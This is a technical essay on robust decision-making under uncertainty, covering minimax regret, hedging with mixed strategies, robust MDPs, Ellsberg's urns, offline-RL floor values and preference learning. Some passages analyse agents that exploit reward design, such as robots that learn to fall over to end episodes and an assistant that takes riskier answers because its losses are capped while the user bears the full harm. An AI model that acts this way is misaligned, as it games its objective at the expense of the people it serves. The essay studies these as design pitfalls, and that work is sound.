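Manski gives two reasons for dividing a population between treatments. Doing so limits how many people can get the wrong one, and it produces evidence. In a hypothetical school district, pupils complete 2.7 grades of high school on average, and nobody knows how a new summer program would affect that average. The district reapplies the formula every year as results come in.

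| Years of results | Possible average with the program | Share of new pupils who get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 grades | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% |

Each year the district uses the minimax-regret division for what it knows at the time, so no year's pupils get a worse division for the sake of later ones. The district still learns within four years that the program works.

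The initial share is much larger than in an ordinary trial. Manski points out that a trial for US drug approval typically gives the new drug to two or three thousand people, out of hundreds of thousands or millions of patients. The formula sets the share by the possible gains and losses, not by how many people the planner would have to include to learn something. An agent that followed the formula could expose a third of a population to something nobody had tried before.

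If the harm is permanent but affects only the people who get the innovation, the planner can account for it in the formula by lowering *L*. With *s* at 0.6 and *U* at 1, lowering *L* from 0 to −10 cuts the share from 40% to about 4%. This works only if the planner includes the harm in the range and keeps it there until the harm would have had time to appear. In the school example, each year's results rule out some bad outcomes for good. But a drug that causes organ damage after ten years could look excellent for the first four, and a planner who raised *L* on that evidence would expand its use before the damage appeared.

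The formula assumes that giving the innovation to one person doesn't affect anyone else, so it no longer applies if the harm can spread. Manski acknowledges that this assumption fails for carbon emissions, because a government can vary its policy between households but they all share one climate. A released organism could be a more extreme case. Suppose that in the bad scenario a release of any size reduces everyone's value from 0.6 to 0. Even the smallest trial then has a possible regret of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for no trial, so minimax regret rejects it.

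But this depends on the size of the possible gain. If the innovation could be worth 3, keeping the status quo has a possible regret of 2.4, and a planner who follows the rule accepts the risk of ruining everyone. In a single decision, the planner wouldn't limit the release to a small trial. When any release exposes the whole population, giving the innovation to more people adds no further risk and misses less of the possible gain, so the planner gives it to at least three quarters of the population. To prevent this, the planner would have to value ruin at below −1.8, so that the possible loss exceeds the possible gain, or rule out such trials separately.

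## Hedging: why a guarantee can improve by mixing in a poorly understood option

Minimax regret leads a planner to divide a population between treatments because it counts missed gains as losses. Maximin ignores missed gains but can also favor a mixture. An agent that commits to one option is fully exposed to the scenario where that option does badly. Adding a second option can reduce this exposure, even if the agent understands the second option poorly and its worst case is lower than the first option's.

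The idea is familiar from zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors, and a burglar will try one of them. If the guard always watches the same door, a burglar who knows this will use the other and never be caught. If the guard watches the front door with probability *x*, the worst-case chance of catching the burglar is the smaller of *x* and 1 − *x*, which is highest when *x* is one half.

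Game theorists call a fixed choice a pure strategy and a random one a mixed strategy. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the burglar can also hold the guard to one half by choosing a door at random. Neither player then gains from learning the other's probabilities, only from learning which door the other has actually picked. (Similar games produce mixed policies in preference learning when people's preferences run in a circle.)

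### Adding an option with a lower worst case

In an invented example, the familiar option F yields 4 in one scenario and 1 in another, while the unfamiliar option G yields 0 in the first and 6 in the second.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| F with probability 2/3, G with probability 1/3 | 8/3 | 8/3 | 8/3 |

If the agent chooses G with probability *q*, it gets 4(1 − *q*) on average in scenario 1 and 1 + 5*q* in scenario 2. As *q* rises, the first average falls and the second rises, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at *q* = 1/3. The guarantee is then 8/3, up from 1 when the agent never chooses G.

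Choosing G with a small probability improves the guarantee whenever G pays more than F in F's worst scenario, however badly G does elsewhere. This holds even though G alone has the lower worst case and the wider range, which make it look like the option a cautious agent should avoid. If G paid −100 in scenario 1, the agent would still choose it about 2.8% of the time, to raise its guarantee from 1 to 1.14.

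If F yielded 4 in both scenarios, there would be nothing to hedge and the agent would never choose G. That is why Manski's maximin planner, who knew exactly what the status quo was worth, gave the innovation no share.

The guarantee of 8/3 is an average over the agent's random choices. In scenario 1, the agent gets 4 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, so a single decision can turn out worse than F's worst case. If the agent can divide a budget and returns are proportional to the amount invested, it can avoid this risk by putting two thirds into F and one third into G, which yields 8/3 in either scenario.

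An agent with definite probabilities has no such reason to mix. F is better on average if the agent gives scenario 1 a probability above 5/9, and G is better if it gives a lower one. At exactly 5/9, both options and every mixture of them are worth 8/3 on average. No strategy can therefore guarantee more than 8/3, because an adversary could choose scenario 1 with probability 5/9.

### When each option can go wrong separately

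The hedge works because a single scenario fixes both values. If the adversary could instead choose the bad value for F and the bad value for G separately, there would be four scenarios, including one in which F is worth 1 and G is worth 0. A mixture is worth 1 − *q* in that scenario, so adding any G lowers the guarantee, and the agent goes back to choosing F alone.

On a graph with F's value on one axis and G's on the other, the original uncertainty set is two points, (4, 0) and (1, 6). Letting the values vary separately adds (4, 6) and (1, 0), which complete a rectangle, so this is called rectangular uncertainty. Hedging no longer helps, because F alone guarantees 1 and any mixture with G yields less than that at (1, 0).

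Which set is right depends on why the values are uncertain. If F is a crop that needs rain and G is one that needs sun, weather that hurts one helps the other, so they can hedge each other. If G's value depends instead on whether the seed merchant is honest, both crops can fail in the same year.

A designer may also choose a rectangular set without meaning to, by estimating each option's value separately and giving each its own interval. Offline agents that compare lower confidence bounds work this way, so their pessimism gives them no reason to hedge. When the options do share a cause, ignoring the connection keeps the agent on its familiar option but lowers the guarantee, from 8/3 to 1 in the example.

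### Hedging over several steps

Researchers have studied this distinction most closely in robust Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a standard model of decisions made in sequence. In each state the agent takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the state and the action. In the robust version, the agent knows only that these probabilities lie in an uncertainty set, and it maximizes its worst-case total reward. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), for example, used past observations to construct a set that contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence.

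In the most restrictive version, the adversary chooses the worst probabilities separately for every action in every state. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, credit Iyengar (2005), along with other researchers, with the result that some optimal policy is then deterministic, always taking the same action in a given state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the reason. If the agent takes action *a* with probability π(*a*), its worst-case value in that state is

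$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\min_{P_a} v(a, P_a)$$

where $P_a$ stands for the transition probabilities after action *a*, and $v(a, P_a)$ for the action's value under them. Each minimum is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the agent's mixture. A weighted average of fixed numbers cannot exceed the largest of them, so the agent may as well take the action with the largest minimum every time.

A less restrictive version still lets the adversary treat each state separately but links the actions within a state. The probabilities that are worst for one action may then be good for another, so the adversary has to compromise. According to *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024), Wiesemann and colleagues observed that randomizing can improve the worst case here. Grand-Clément proves that a mixture of *k* + 1 actions is enough if *k* independent numbers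 describe the uncertainty in a state.

One of Grand-Clément's examples resembles the guard and the burglar. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability *p* and to a bad state otherwise, and the other action reverses these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. An agent that always takes the same action might never reach the good state, whereas one that chooses by tossing a fair coin reaches it half the time, whatever *p* is.

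If *p* can only be 0 or 1, the agent needs to hedge only once. Its first move reveals which action is right, and it takes that action from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this plan guarantees a total reward of 4.29, compared with 2.37 for tossing a coin every time. But if *p* can be anything from 0 to 1, the advantage disappears, because the worst case is then *p* = 1/2, where both actions are equally good and the agent has nothing useful to learn.

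Uncertainty can also link different states, so the set is not rectangular in either sense. The agent may then hedge in one state against what could happen in another. In a second example from Grand-Clément, an agent is equally likely to start in either of two states, and the payoffs in both depend on the same unknown *p*, between 0 and 1. In the first state, its best action earns 1 − *p*. In the second, it can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble worth 2*p* − 1.

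An agent that knew it would start in the second state would take the safe action, because the gamble could lose 1. When either start is possible, always playing safe guarantees an average of 0, since *p* might be 1 and the first state would then yield nothing. If the agent gambles half the time in the second state, its guarantee rises to 1/4, because the gamble succeeds exactly when the first state yields nothing.

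So the agent partly gives up an action whose value it knows exactly, to protect itself against a state it could have started in but didn't. The hedge works only if the agent keeps to its original plan. If it recalculated its worst case after learning it was in the second state, it would take the safe action, much as Grünwald and Halpern's doctor abandoned the best plan after seeing the patient's address.

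Designers have a practical reason to assume that uncertainty is rectangular. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) explains that, for uncertainty sets with flat sides, rectangular problems can be solved efficiently while non-rectangular ones are NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. It adds that the sets that make the best use of the data are often not rectangular. Whether an agent mixes in unfamiliar actions may therefore depend on an assumption its designers made to keep the calculation manageable.

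Ho and colleagues report that linking the actions within a state, instead of making the simpler assumption, makes the agent less conservative and typically improves its performance, for instance when the uncertainty set comes from data. Simulations in an earlier paper, *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), suggest that sets in which a few common factors drive the uncertainty across states are less conservative than sets that treat each state separately.

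### Ellsberg's urns and Raiffa's coin

The same question arises in a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (Saito, 2014) describes two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One holds exactly 50 of each color, and the other holds them in an unknown ratio. Many people don't care which color they bet on but strictly prefer to bet on the known urn. No definite probability can explain this. Someone who thinks red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn must think black has more than an even chance, and should bet on black there.

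Howard Raiffa replied the same year that such people could toss a fair coin and bet on red in the unknown urn if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Whatever the color of the ball, this bet wins half the time, so the unknown urn offers the same even chance as the known one.

*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) uses a version in which the bet on the known urn wins only 49% of the time. Under maximin, a bet on either color in the unknown urn has a worst case of zero, so an agent that must pick a single bet chooses the known urn. If the agent can toss a coin to choose between the two colors, it can guarantee a 50% chance of winning. It then abandons the known urn for a mixture of two bets that it ranked below the known urn individually.

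Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler built a theory in 1989 for people who are averse to this kind of uncertainty. The decision-maker has a set *C* of probability distributions instead of a single one, and values a bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If *f(s)* is the utility that bet *f* pays in state *s*, its value is

$$U(f) = \min_{p \in C} \sum_s p(s)\, f(s)$$

One of their axioms, called uncertainty aversion, concerns mixtures. If a person is indifferent between *f* and *g*, they must like an equal mixture of the two at least as much:

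$$f \sim g \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}f + \tfrac{1}{2}g \,\succsim\, f$$

The preference is weak because mixing doesn't always help. For example, mixing two bets that fail in the same state provides no hedge. Another axiom implies that mixing each of two bets with the same constant payoff never changes which one the person prefers, because a constant payoff is no higher in the states where a bet does badly.

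The mixture in the axiom averages payoffs within each state. Betting on red pays 1 if the ball is red and 0 if it is black, betting on black pays the reverse, and the mixture pays 1/2 either way. As Saito points out, this average is not the same as a coin toss. Raiffa's argument needs the further assumption that the toss is as good as the average.

### When the adversary moves after the coin

Raiffa assesses the toss separately for each color of ball and finds an even chance of winning with either color. One could instead assess it separately for each side of the coin. The person then holds a bet on red from an unknown urn after heads, or a bet on black after tails, so the uncertainty remains. Saito accepts both views but thinks the second makes more sense to someone who believes the draw follows the toss. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) observe that the Anscombe–Aumann framework, which economists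 commonly use for such axioms, implicitly settles the ambiguous event first.

The hedge can fail if the adversary chooses the scenario after seeing which option the agent has drawn. In the F and G example, such an adversary answers F with scenario 2 and G with scenario 1, so the mixture guarantees only 1 − *q*, the same as under rectangular uncertainty. Grand-Clément shows that, in general, separate uncertainty for each action corresponds to a game in which the adversary moves after seeing the action, while separate uncertainty for each state corresponds to one in which both players move at once.

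A divided budget doesn't have this weakness. An adversary that sees two thirds of the money in F and one third in G must still choose one scenario for both parts, and the agent gets 8/3 in either scenario. An agent facing an adversary that might read its random numbers should therefore divide its resources if it can.

The uncertain outcome usually doesn't depend on the coin toss. If someone filled the urn before the toss and nobody touches it afterwards, the coin matches the ball half the time, whether the toss or the draw comes first. For cases where the agent isn't sure, Saito's formula uses a parameter δ, between 0 and 1, for how strongly the agent believes that randomizing removes the uncertainty. The value of a mixture is δ times its value if Raiffa is right that randomizing removes the uncertainty, plus 1 − δ times its value if the uncertainty remains.

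In the F and G example, raising *q* toward 1/3 adds 5*q* to the first value and subtracts *q* from the second. Mixing is worthwhile whenever 5δ exceeds 1 − δ, which means δ is above 1/6. If we interpret δ as the probability that an opponent cannot see the draw, any probability above 1/6 justifies the full hedge of *q* = 1/3.

The agent must also act on the result of its draw. Its worst case is now 0 if it drew G and 1 if it drew F, while a new draw would again guarantee 8/3. An agent that reconsidered each time would therefore keep drawing and never act. Kuzmics and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the urns, where a person averse to uncertainty will want to toss the coin again after every toss.

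They also tested whether people accept Raiffa's argument. Some participants could choose a coin bet, in which a third party tossed a coin after the experimenters had drawn the balls, and the experimenters then placed the matching bet. This procedure fixed the timing of the toss and committed participants to its result. Other participants were not offered the coin bet, but could still imagine tossing a coin. Some participants also watched two videos. One explained that the coin bet wins half the time whichever ball is drawn, and the other that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed.

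| | Bet on the known urn (49%) | Chose the coin (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin available, no videos | 37% | 26% |
| Coin available, both videos | 23% | 55% |
| No coin available, no videos | 45% | – |
| No coin available, both videos | 58% | – |

Many people apparently hadn't noticed the hedge until somebody explained it. Among those who had to toss an imaginary coin, the explanation did not make the known urn less popular. Each group had only 54 to 60 people, and the fall from 37% to 23% narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference between 58% and 23% is much clearer, though Kuzmics and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison.

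### Equal division among assets

With many options, hedging can lead an agent to ignore its own estimates. In *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011) consider an investor who divides money among *N* assets and has an estimate of how their returns are jointly distributed. The uncertainty set contains every joint distribution within a distance κ of the estimate. For a broad class of risk measures, a portfolio with shares *w* has a worst-case risk of

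$$R(w) + C\,\kappa\,\|w\|$$

where *R(w)* is its risk according to the estimate, *C* is a constant and ‖*w*‖ measures how concentrated the portfolio is. The shares must add up to 1, so ‖*w*‖ is lowest when they are all equal. As κ grows, the second term outweighs the first and the best portfolio approaches an equal division.

This was tested on 151 weeks of returns for seven market indices, covering stocks, bonds, gold and property. When the investor minimized the average loss in the worst outcomes, equal division became exactly optimal once κ reached 0.026. When the investor instead minimized the expected loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation, the best portfolio quickly came close to equal division but never reached it.

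An invented example shows how the formula works. An investor who cares only about expected returns and cannot short either asset expects 5% from a familiar asset and 2% from an unfamiliar one. The adversary can lower the two expected returns by a total of κ percentage points, and it does the most damage by taking them all from the return on the larger holding. If κ is 4, putting everything in the familiar asset guarantees an expected return of 1%. Splitting the money equally guarantees 1.5%, because the portfolio's expected return is 3.5% and the adversary can lower it by only 2 points. An equal split is best whenever κ is above 3, the gap between the two estimates.

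In the comments on a forum summary of the result, *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, one reader suggested that diversification helps because making several assets bad at once uses up more of the permitted distance. This fits better than the other explanation raised there, that diversification reduces variance, which can't be the whole explanation because the investor in the invented case doesn't care about variance. Under rectangular uncertainty, where the adversary could take κ points from each asset separately, every portfolio would lose κ, so here too the hedge would disappear and the investor would put everything in the familiar asset.

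Equal division also depends on all the assets being similarly ambiguous, which the forum post calls a strong assumption. The distance in the formula treats an error of a given size the same for every asset. If lowering the unfamiliar asset's return by four points instead used only as much of κ as lowering the familiar asset's return by one point, the unfamiliar asset's share at high ambiguity would fall from one half to one fifth. Under another of the distances that Pflug and colleagues allow, it would fall to about 6%.

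Pflug and colleagues do not recommend equal division as a general strategy, and they note that their proof doesn't cover the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative measure of distance. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, add that investors can often estimate the returns of individual assets quite accurately. When they can, a set that allows large errors in all of these estimates overstates their uncertainty.

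The forum post treats the result as an argument against paralysis. If doing nothing is as ambiguous as every other option, it gets only a 1/*N* share of the mix. But if the agent knows exactly what doing nothing is worth, the adversary can damage only the other options, and if those are ambiguous enough, the agent does nothing at all.

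## Floor values: when the unknown is scored above known losses

An agent can hedge only if it can estimate what each option is worth in each scenario. For many states and actions it can't, so its designers have to choose a floor value, which is the value the algorithm assigns to outcomes it treats as unknown. A pessimistic agent sticks to familiar options only if they score above the floor. When they all score below it, the same algorithm leads the agent to choose an unfamiliar option instead.

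### MOReL and its halt state

Some offline algorithms set the floor explicitly. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) describes one that learns a model of its environment from a fixed dataset, then plans inside an altered version of that model.

A detector labels each combination of state and action as known or unknown. A combination is known if the algorithm can guarantee that the model predicts it to within a chosen margin, so the detector may label a combination unknown even though the model predicts it well. In the altered model, every unknown combination leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. Known combinations keep their usual rewards.

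Under the theory's assumptions, real rewards lie between −*R*<sub>max</sub> and *R*<sub>max</sub>, and κ equals *R*<sub>max</sub>, so no real outcome is worse than halting. A policy's value in the altered model is therefore a lower bound on its real value, apart from a margin for errors in what the algorithm has learned.

Kidambi and colleagues used a simpler version in their experiments. They trained four neural networks to predict the next state, and treated a combination of state and action as unknown if the predictions differed by more than a threshold. A simulated run that reached an unknown combination ended with a single large penalty, between 30 and 200 below the lowest reward in the data.

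In one test on hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, the penalty was zero, so entering an unknown region only ended the run. The threshold in the table is a multiple of the largest disagreement among the networks on the dataset.

| Threshold | Value in the altered model | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
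| No halting | 3,656 | 2,810 |

Even with no penalty, halting at a moderate threshold improved the real result by more than a quarter. Kidambi and colleagues report that in tasks that mainly reward forward motion, the size of the penalty wasn't crucial "as long as it was ≤ 0". They left open its effect in other environments.

A floor of zero works for hopper because the robot earns a positive reward for nearly every step it stays upright. If a run ends early, the robot loses thousands of points of future reward, so zero is far below what familiar behavior earns.

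### When every familiar step has a cost

Suppose instead that familiar behavior costs 1 at every step, forever, and the agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ of 0.9 per step. (This example is invented.) The value of carrying on is

$$-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 - \dots = -\frac{1}{1-0.9} = -10$$

If the algorithm scores the unknown at zero, the agent prefers to halt. Even if it loses 1 on the step into HALT, its total loss is 1 instead of 10. But HALT exists only in the agent's model. A real machine that enters an unknown region keeps running, and its losses there may be higher than before.

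To restore caution, the designer has to make halting worse than −10. If the familiar cost is *c* per step and the halt penalty recurs forever, the condition is

$$-\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma} < -\frac{c}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \kappa > c$$

so here the penalty must exceed 1 per step. If the agent pays it only once, it must exceed *c*/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this case and 100 if γ is 0.99. A single penalty that looks severe can therefore be too small. In the practical version of MOReL, the setting for hopper was 50 below the lowest reward in the data. In a task costing 1 per step, this would score the unknown at −51, and with a γ of 0.99 the agent would head straight for it.

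The result of the comparison can also depend on the agent's state. Suppose the costs stop when the agent reaches a goal, and entering the unknown carries a single penalty of 5. With γ at 0.9, walking six steps costs 4.7 and walking seven costs 5.2. An agent six steps from the goal therefore walks to it, but an agent seven steps away enters the unknown. A designer who tested the agent only near the goal would conclude that it was cautious.

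In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a similar result for AIμ, a theoretical agent that knows its environment exactly and maximizes expected reward. They allow the probabilities in an environment model to add up to less than 1, and interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and takes no actions. The agent collects no reward after death, so its value is then zero, even though nobody specified that number.

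If rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore reverses its behavior.

This is surprising because adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change how policies rank. If the process never ends, adding *b* to each reward raises every policy's value by *b*/(1 − γ). But a policy that ends the process early collects the constant fewer times. In the example above, adding 2 to every reward raises the value of familiar behavior from −10 to 10 and leaves the value of stopping at 0. AIμ is neither pessimistic nor uncertain, so its preference reverses only because of where the rewards lie relative to zero.

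### Staying within the data by falling over

Offline algorithms usually assign a future value of zero to a state that ends an episode. This matters for the robots that stayed upright after training on the wrong rewards. Li and colleagues say they removed the recorded falls because marking a fall as the end of an episode in effect adds a state to the data that the agent can never leave. An agent could then stay within the data support forever by falling over.

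The three wrong rewards would probably have had different effects if the falls had stayed in. With random rewards between 0 and 1, a robot gains by staying upright, because every further step adds reward. With zero rewards, it gains nothing either way. The true reward includes a bonus for staying up, so negating it makes the reward for most upright steps negative, and ending the episode at zero would be attractive.

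Removing the falls changed the data as well as the rewards, so Li and colleagues also trained agents on the true reward without the falls. They report that ATAC and PSPI, the two provably pessimistic algorithms, performed similarly with and without the falls, while IQL and CQL did significantly worse without them. On hopper's expert data, ATAC and PSPI kept the robot up for more than 990 steps in both cases. Removing the falls cut the average from 993 steps to 238 with IQL, and from 907 to 18 with CQL. Li and colleagues suggest that training became less stable without the signals that end an episode. On walker2d's expert data, however, all four algorithms kept the robot up for nearly the full 1,000 steps whether or not the data included falls.

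On hopper's random data, removing the falls helped PSPI about as much as ATAC. With PSPI, robots stayed up for 517 steps on average instead of 99. A likely reason is that when the data include falls, the algorithm knows that a fall ends the episode at zero. Without them, a falling robot is heading for states with no data, which a pessimistic algorithm can score much lower. (The ablation used only the true reward, so it doesn't directly test whether wrong rewards would have taught robots to fall.)

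ATAC and PSPI also have a lot of room to lower their estimates. Their settings let an estimated value fall to

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\min(-1,\; \tilde r_{\min})$$

where $\tilde r_{\min}$ is the lowest labelled reward. With γ at 0.99 and a lowest reward of −1, this limit is −200, while receiving −1 forever would be worth −100. Because the limit falls with the labels, negated rewards cannot push familiar behavior below it.

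Li and colleagues used the same mechanism in their robot-arm tasks by ending an episode when the arm reached its goal. A successful recording is then treated as continuing forever at the goal, while a failed one stops after 500 steps. To stay within the data, the agent therefore has to complete the task.

### Adding a constant to every reward

An algorithm can have a floor that nobody chose. Many learning programs use a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and its estimates usually start near zero. Training changes the estimates for actions the agent has tried, but estimates for very different actions may stay near their starting values, which then serve as the floor.

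In *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of adding the same constant *b* to every reward. In a process that never ends, this raises all true values by *b*/(1 − γ) and leaves the best policy unchanged. But the network's starting estimates don't change, so learning from the shifted rewards is like learning from the original ones with starting estimates of −*b*/(1 − γ).

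Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, a familiar action is worth 2, and the estimate for an untried action is still 0. Adding 0.5 to every reward raises the familiar action's estimate to 7, so the agent has even less reason to try anything else. Subtracting 0.5 instead lowers that estimate to −3, and the agent tries the other action.

Sun and colleagues found this pattern in three sets of experiments. In the offline experiments, they added positive and negative constants to the rewards of two existing algorithms, BCQ and CQL. Positive constants improved performance in all of these experiments and negative constants reduced it. The constants had this effect even on CQL, which is already explicitly pessimistic because it lowers its estimates for actions outside the data.

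Negative constants became useful when agents could gather new data. On a classic control problem and four navigation tasks, subtracting 0.5 from every reward helped a standard learning program explore. For simulated robots, the researchers trained three value networks, with constants of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and chose one at random for each policy update. This method did better than the standard algorithm in all five environments.

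The navigation experiments also showed how a bonus for novelty can discourage exploration. In random network distillation, the agent gets an extra reward that starts high and shrinks as it revisits a state. Because the bonus is positive, it raises the estimates for actions the agent has already tried above those for actions it hasn't. In these experiments, the method did worse than using no bonus. When Sun and colleagues subtracted 1 from the bonus, the method did better than the standard program, and subtracting 1.5 improved it further.

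Sun and colleagues have no theory for choosing the constant. A designer who rescales rewards for convenience may therefore change how the agent treats unfamiliar actions without noticing, since the best policy on paper stays the same. (If the offset differs between scenarios, it can also change which scenario is worst, a problem that arises in preference learning.)

### The horizon effect in chess

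Chess programs apply worst-case reasoning to a real opponent. A traditional program examines its possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on to a fixed depth, then chooses the move with the best result against the strongest replies. At the end of each line, it estimates the value of the position, largely by counting the pieces. This estimate stands in for all the play beyond that point, so it serves the same purpose as a floor value.

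Berliner's *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) named the resulting errors the horizon effect. Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), pointed out that anything the final estimate cannot detect doesn't exist for the program. For instance, material may be equal while one side is about to capture the other's queen. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* discusses a position from the thesis in which black pawns are certain to win a white bishop, but a program looking three half-moves ahead can go wrong.

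In an invented example, White has a trapped bishop, worth 3, that Black can capture on the next move. If White makes an ordinary move, the program's search of three half-moves includes the capture, so it scores the line at −3. White could instead attack the black queen with a pawn that Black has to capture at once. The search then covers the pawn's advance, its capture and another white move. Black would take the bishop on the fourth half-move, which is beyond the search, so the program scores this line at −1 and gives up the pawn.

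The bishop is still trapped on the next turn, and the program makes the same comparison. If it finds three such pawn moves, it loses three pawns and then the bishop, a total of 6 points of material instead of 3. In a passage quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, the computer scientist Tony Marsland described these as delaying moves that hide an inevitable loss beyond the program's maximum search depth.

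Each of these moves follows from the program's worst-case rule, since −1 is better than −3. The error is in the estimate of what happens after the search ends, which counts the bishop as safe. A program that searched five half-moves ahead would still find the capture after a single delaying move, but two in a row could put it beyond the search depth again.

Berliner proposed searching each line until everything that goes into the final estimate has settled, instead of stopping at a fixed depth. CAPS-II, a program based on this idea, regularly searched 10 half-moves ahead, while the best programs of the time searched about 5. It solved many tactical problems that those programs could not, although it did not play a complete game well.

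### Agents close to ruin

An agent may also have a floor because it cannot lose more than it has. In another invented example, a firm has 2 in the bank and owes 5 tomorrow. A familiar contract pays exactly 2, so the firm would certainly go bankrupt. An unfamiliar one pays between 0 and 6, so it might save the firm. If bankruptcy is equally bad whatever the shortfall, the unfamiliar contract cannot turn out worse than the familiar one.

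The contracts tie under maximin because bankruptcy is the worst case for both. Minimax regret selects the unfamiliar one, as would an agent that gave any probability above zero to a payment of 3 or more. If the firm owed 4 instead of 5, the familiar contract would be enough for the firm to survive, and maximin would select it.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation for agents that maximize expected reward over a limited number of steps. Gains add to the agent's budget, losses reduce it, and the agent stops when the budget reaches zero. A loss larger than the remaining budget counts only as the loss of that budget.

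One of their examples is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's goodwill. It can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one. The last column is for an assistant with a budget of 10 and one step left.

| Action | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
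| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the moderate answer if its goodwill budget is large enough. With a budget of only 10, it counts losses of 20 and 100 as 10 each, though the user may still suffer the full loss. It therefore picks the very detailed answer, which is less likely to go wrong but much worse when it does.

The assistant makes the risky choice only when its budget and the number of remaining steps are both small, so it has little future reward to lose. If it expects a long conversation, it asks for more detail while its budget is low, because running out would make it lose all later reward. As with hopper, large future rewards make ending the run unattractive even without a penalty.

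Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that heavier penalties don't solve the problem. Changing the reward of −100 to −1,000 has no effect on an assistant with a budget of 10. The designer would have to make a safer action more attractive, for instance by raising the reward for asking to more than 9. The assistant in this example knows the probabilities, so the very detailed answer is risky but not unfamiliar. But the budget would limit the loss from an unfamiliar action in the same way, however bad its worst outcome.

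### Rewards with a lowest value

If an agent's rewards have a lowest possible value, its losses are limited even when it has no budget. MOReL's theory sets the floor for the unknown at this value, so a familiar option can score as low as the unknown but no lower. If the agent's best familiar policy earns the lowest reward, −*R*<sub>max</sub>, at every step, entering the unknown does not lower its score.

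Under maximin, the familiar option ties with the unknown if it earns the lowest reward forever in a single scenario, even if it isn't bad on average. Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor in such a tie, but an agent without a mentor has no reason to stick with the familiar option.

Maximin still favors the familiar option as long as its worst case is even slightly above the floor. An agent that maximizes expected reward becomes less cautious more gradually as the reward from familiar behavior falls. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an unfamiliar action will earn either 1 at every step or 0 at every step. If familiar behavior earns 0.9 per step, the agent switches only when the chance of earning 1 is above 90%, but a chance above 5% is enough if familiar behavior earns 0.05.

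A designer can avoid this by putting the floor below the range of real rewards, as Ebtekar and Cohen do with their reward of −*L*. If the unfamiliar action's bad result counts as −*L* per step and familiar behavior earns *v*, the agent switches only when the chance of success *p* satisfies

$$p > \frac{v + L}{1 + L}$$

With *v* at 0.05, raising *L* from 0 to 99 raises the required chance of success from 5% to just over 99%. With *v* at 0.9, the same change raises it from 90% to 99.9%. Even at the higher *L*, the agent with poor familiar options is more willing to try something new, accepting almost ten times the chance of failure that the other agent will.

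## Preference learning: what the worst case is measured against

A designer can set a floor below all real rewards only if their range is known, and it usually isn't when an AI system learns what is valuable from people's choices. People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score one, so developers of language models mostly collect comparisons. Comparisons show how much better one answer is than another but provide no zero point, and a pessimistic agent's choice can depend on where its designers put the zero.

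### Learning rewards from comparisons

Developers commonly use a formula named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If *r(a)* is the reward of answer *a*, the probability that a person prefers *a* to *b* is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is 1 higher wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is 3 higher wins 95%. Developers train a reward model, usually a neural network, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, describe the usual next step, in which developers train the language model's policy π to maximize

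$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

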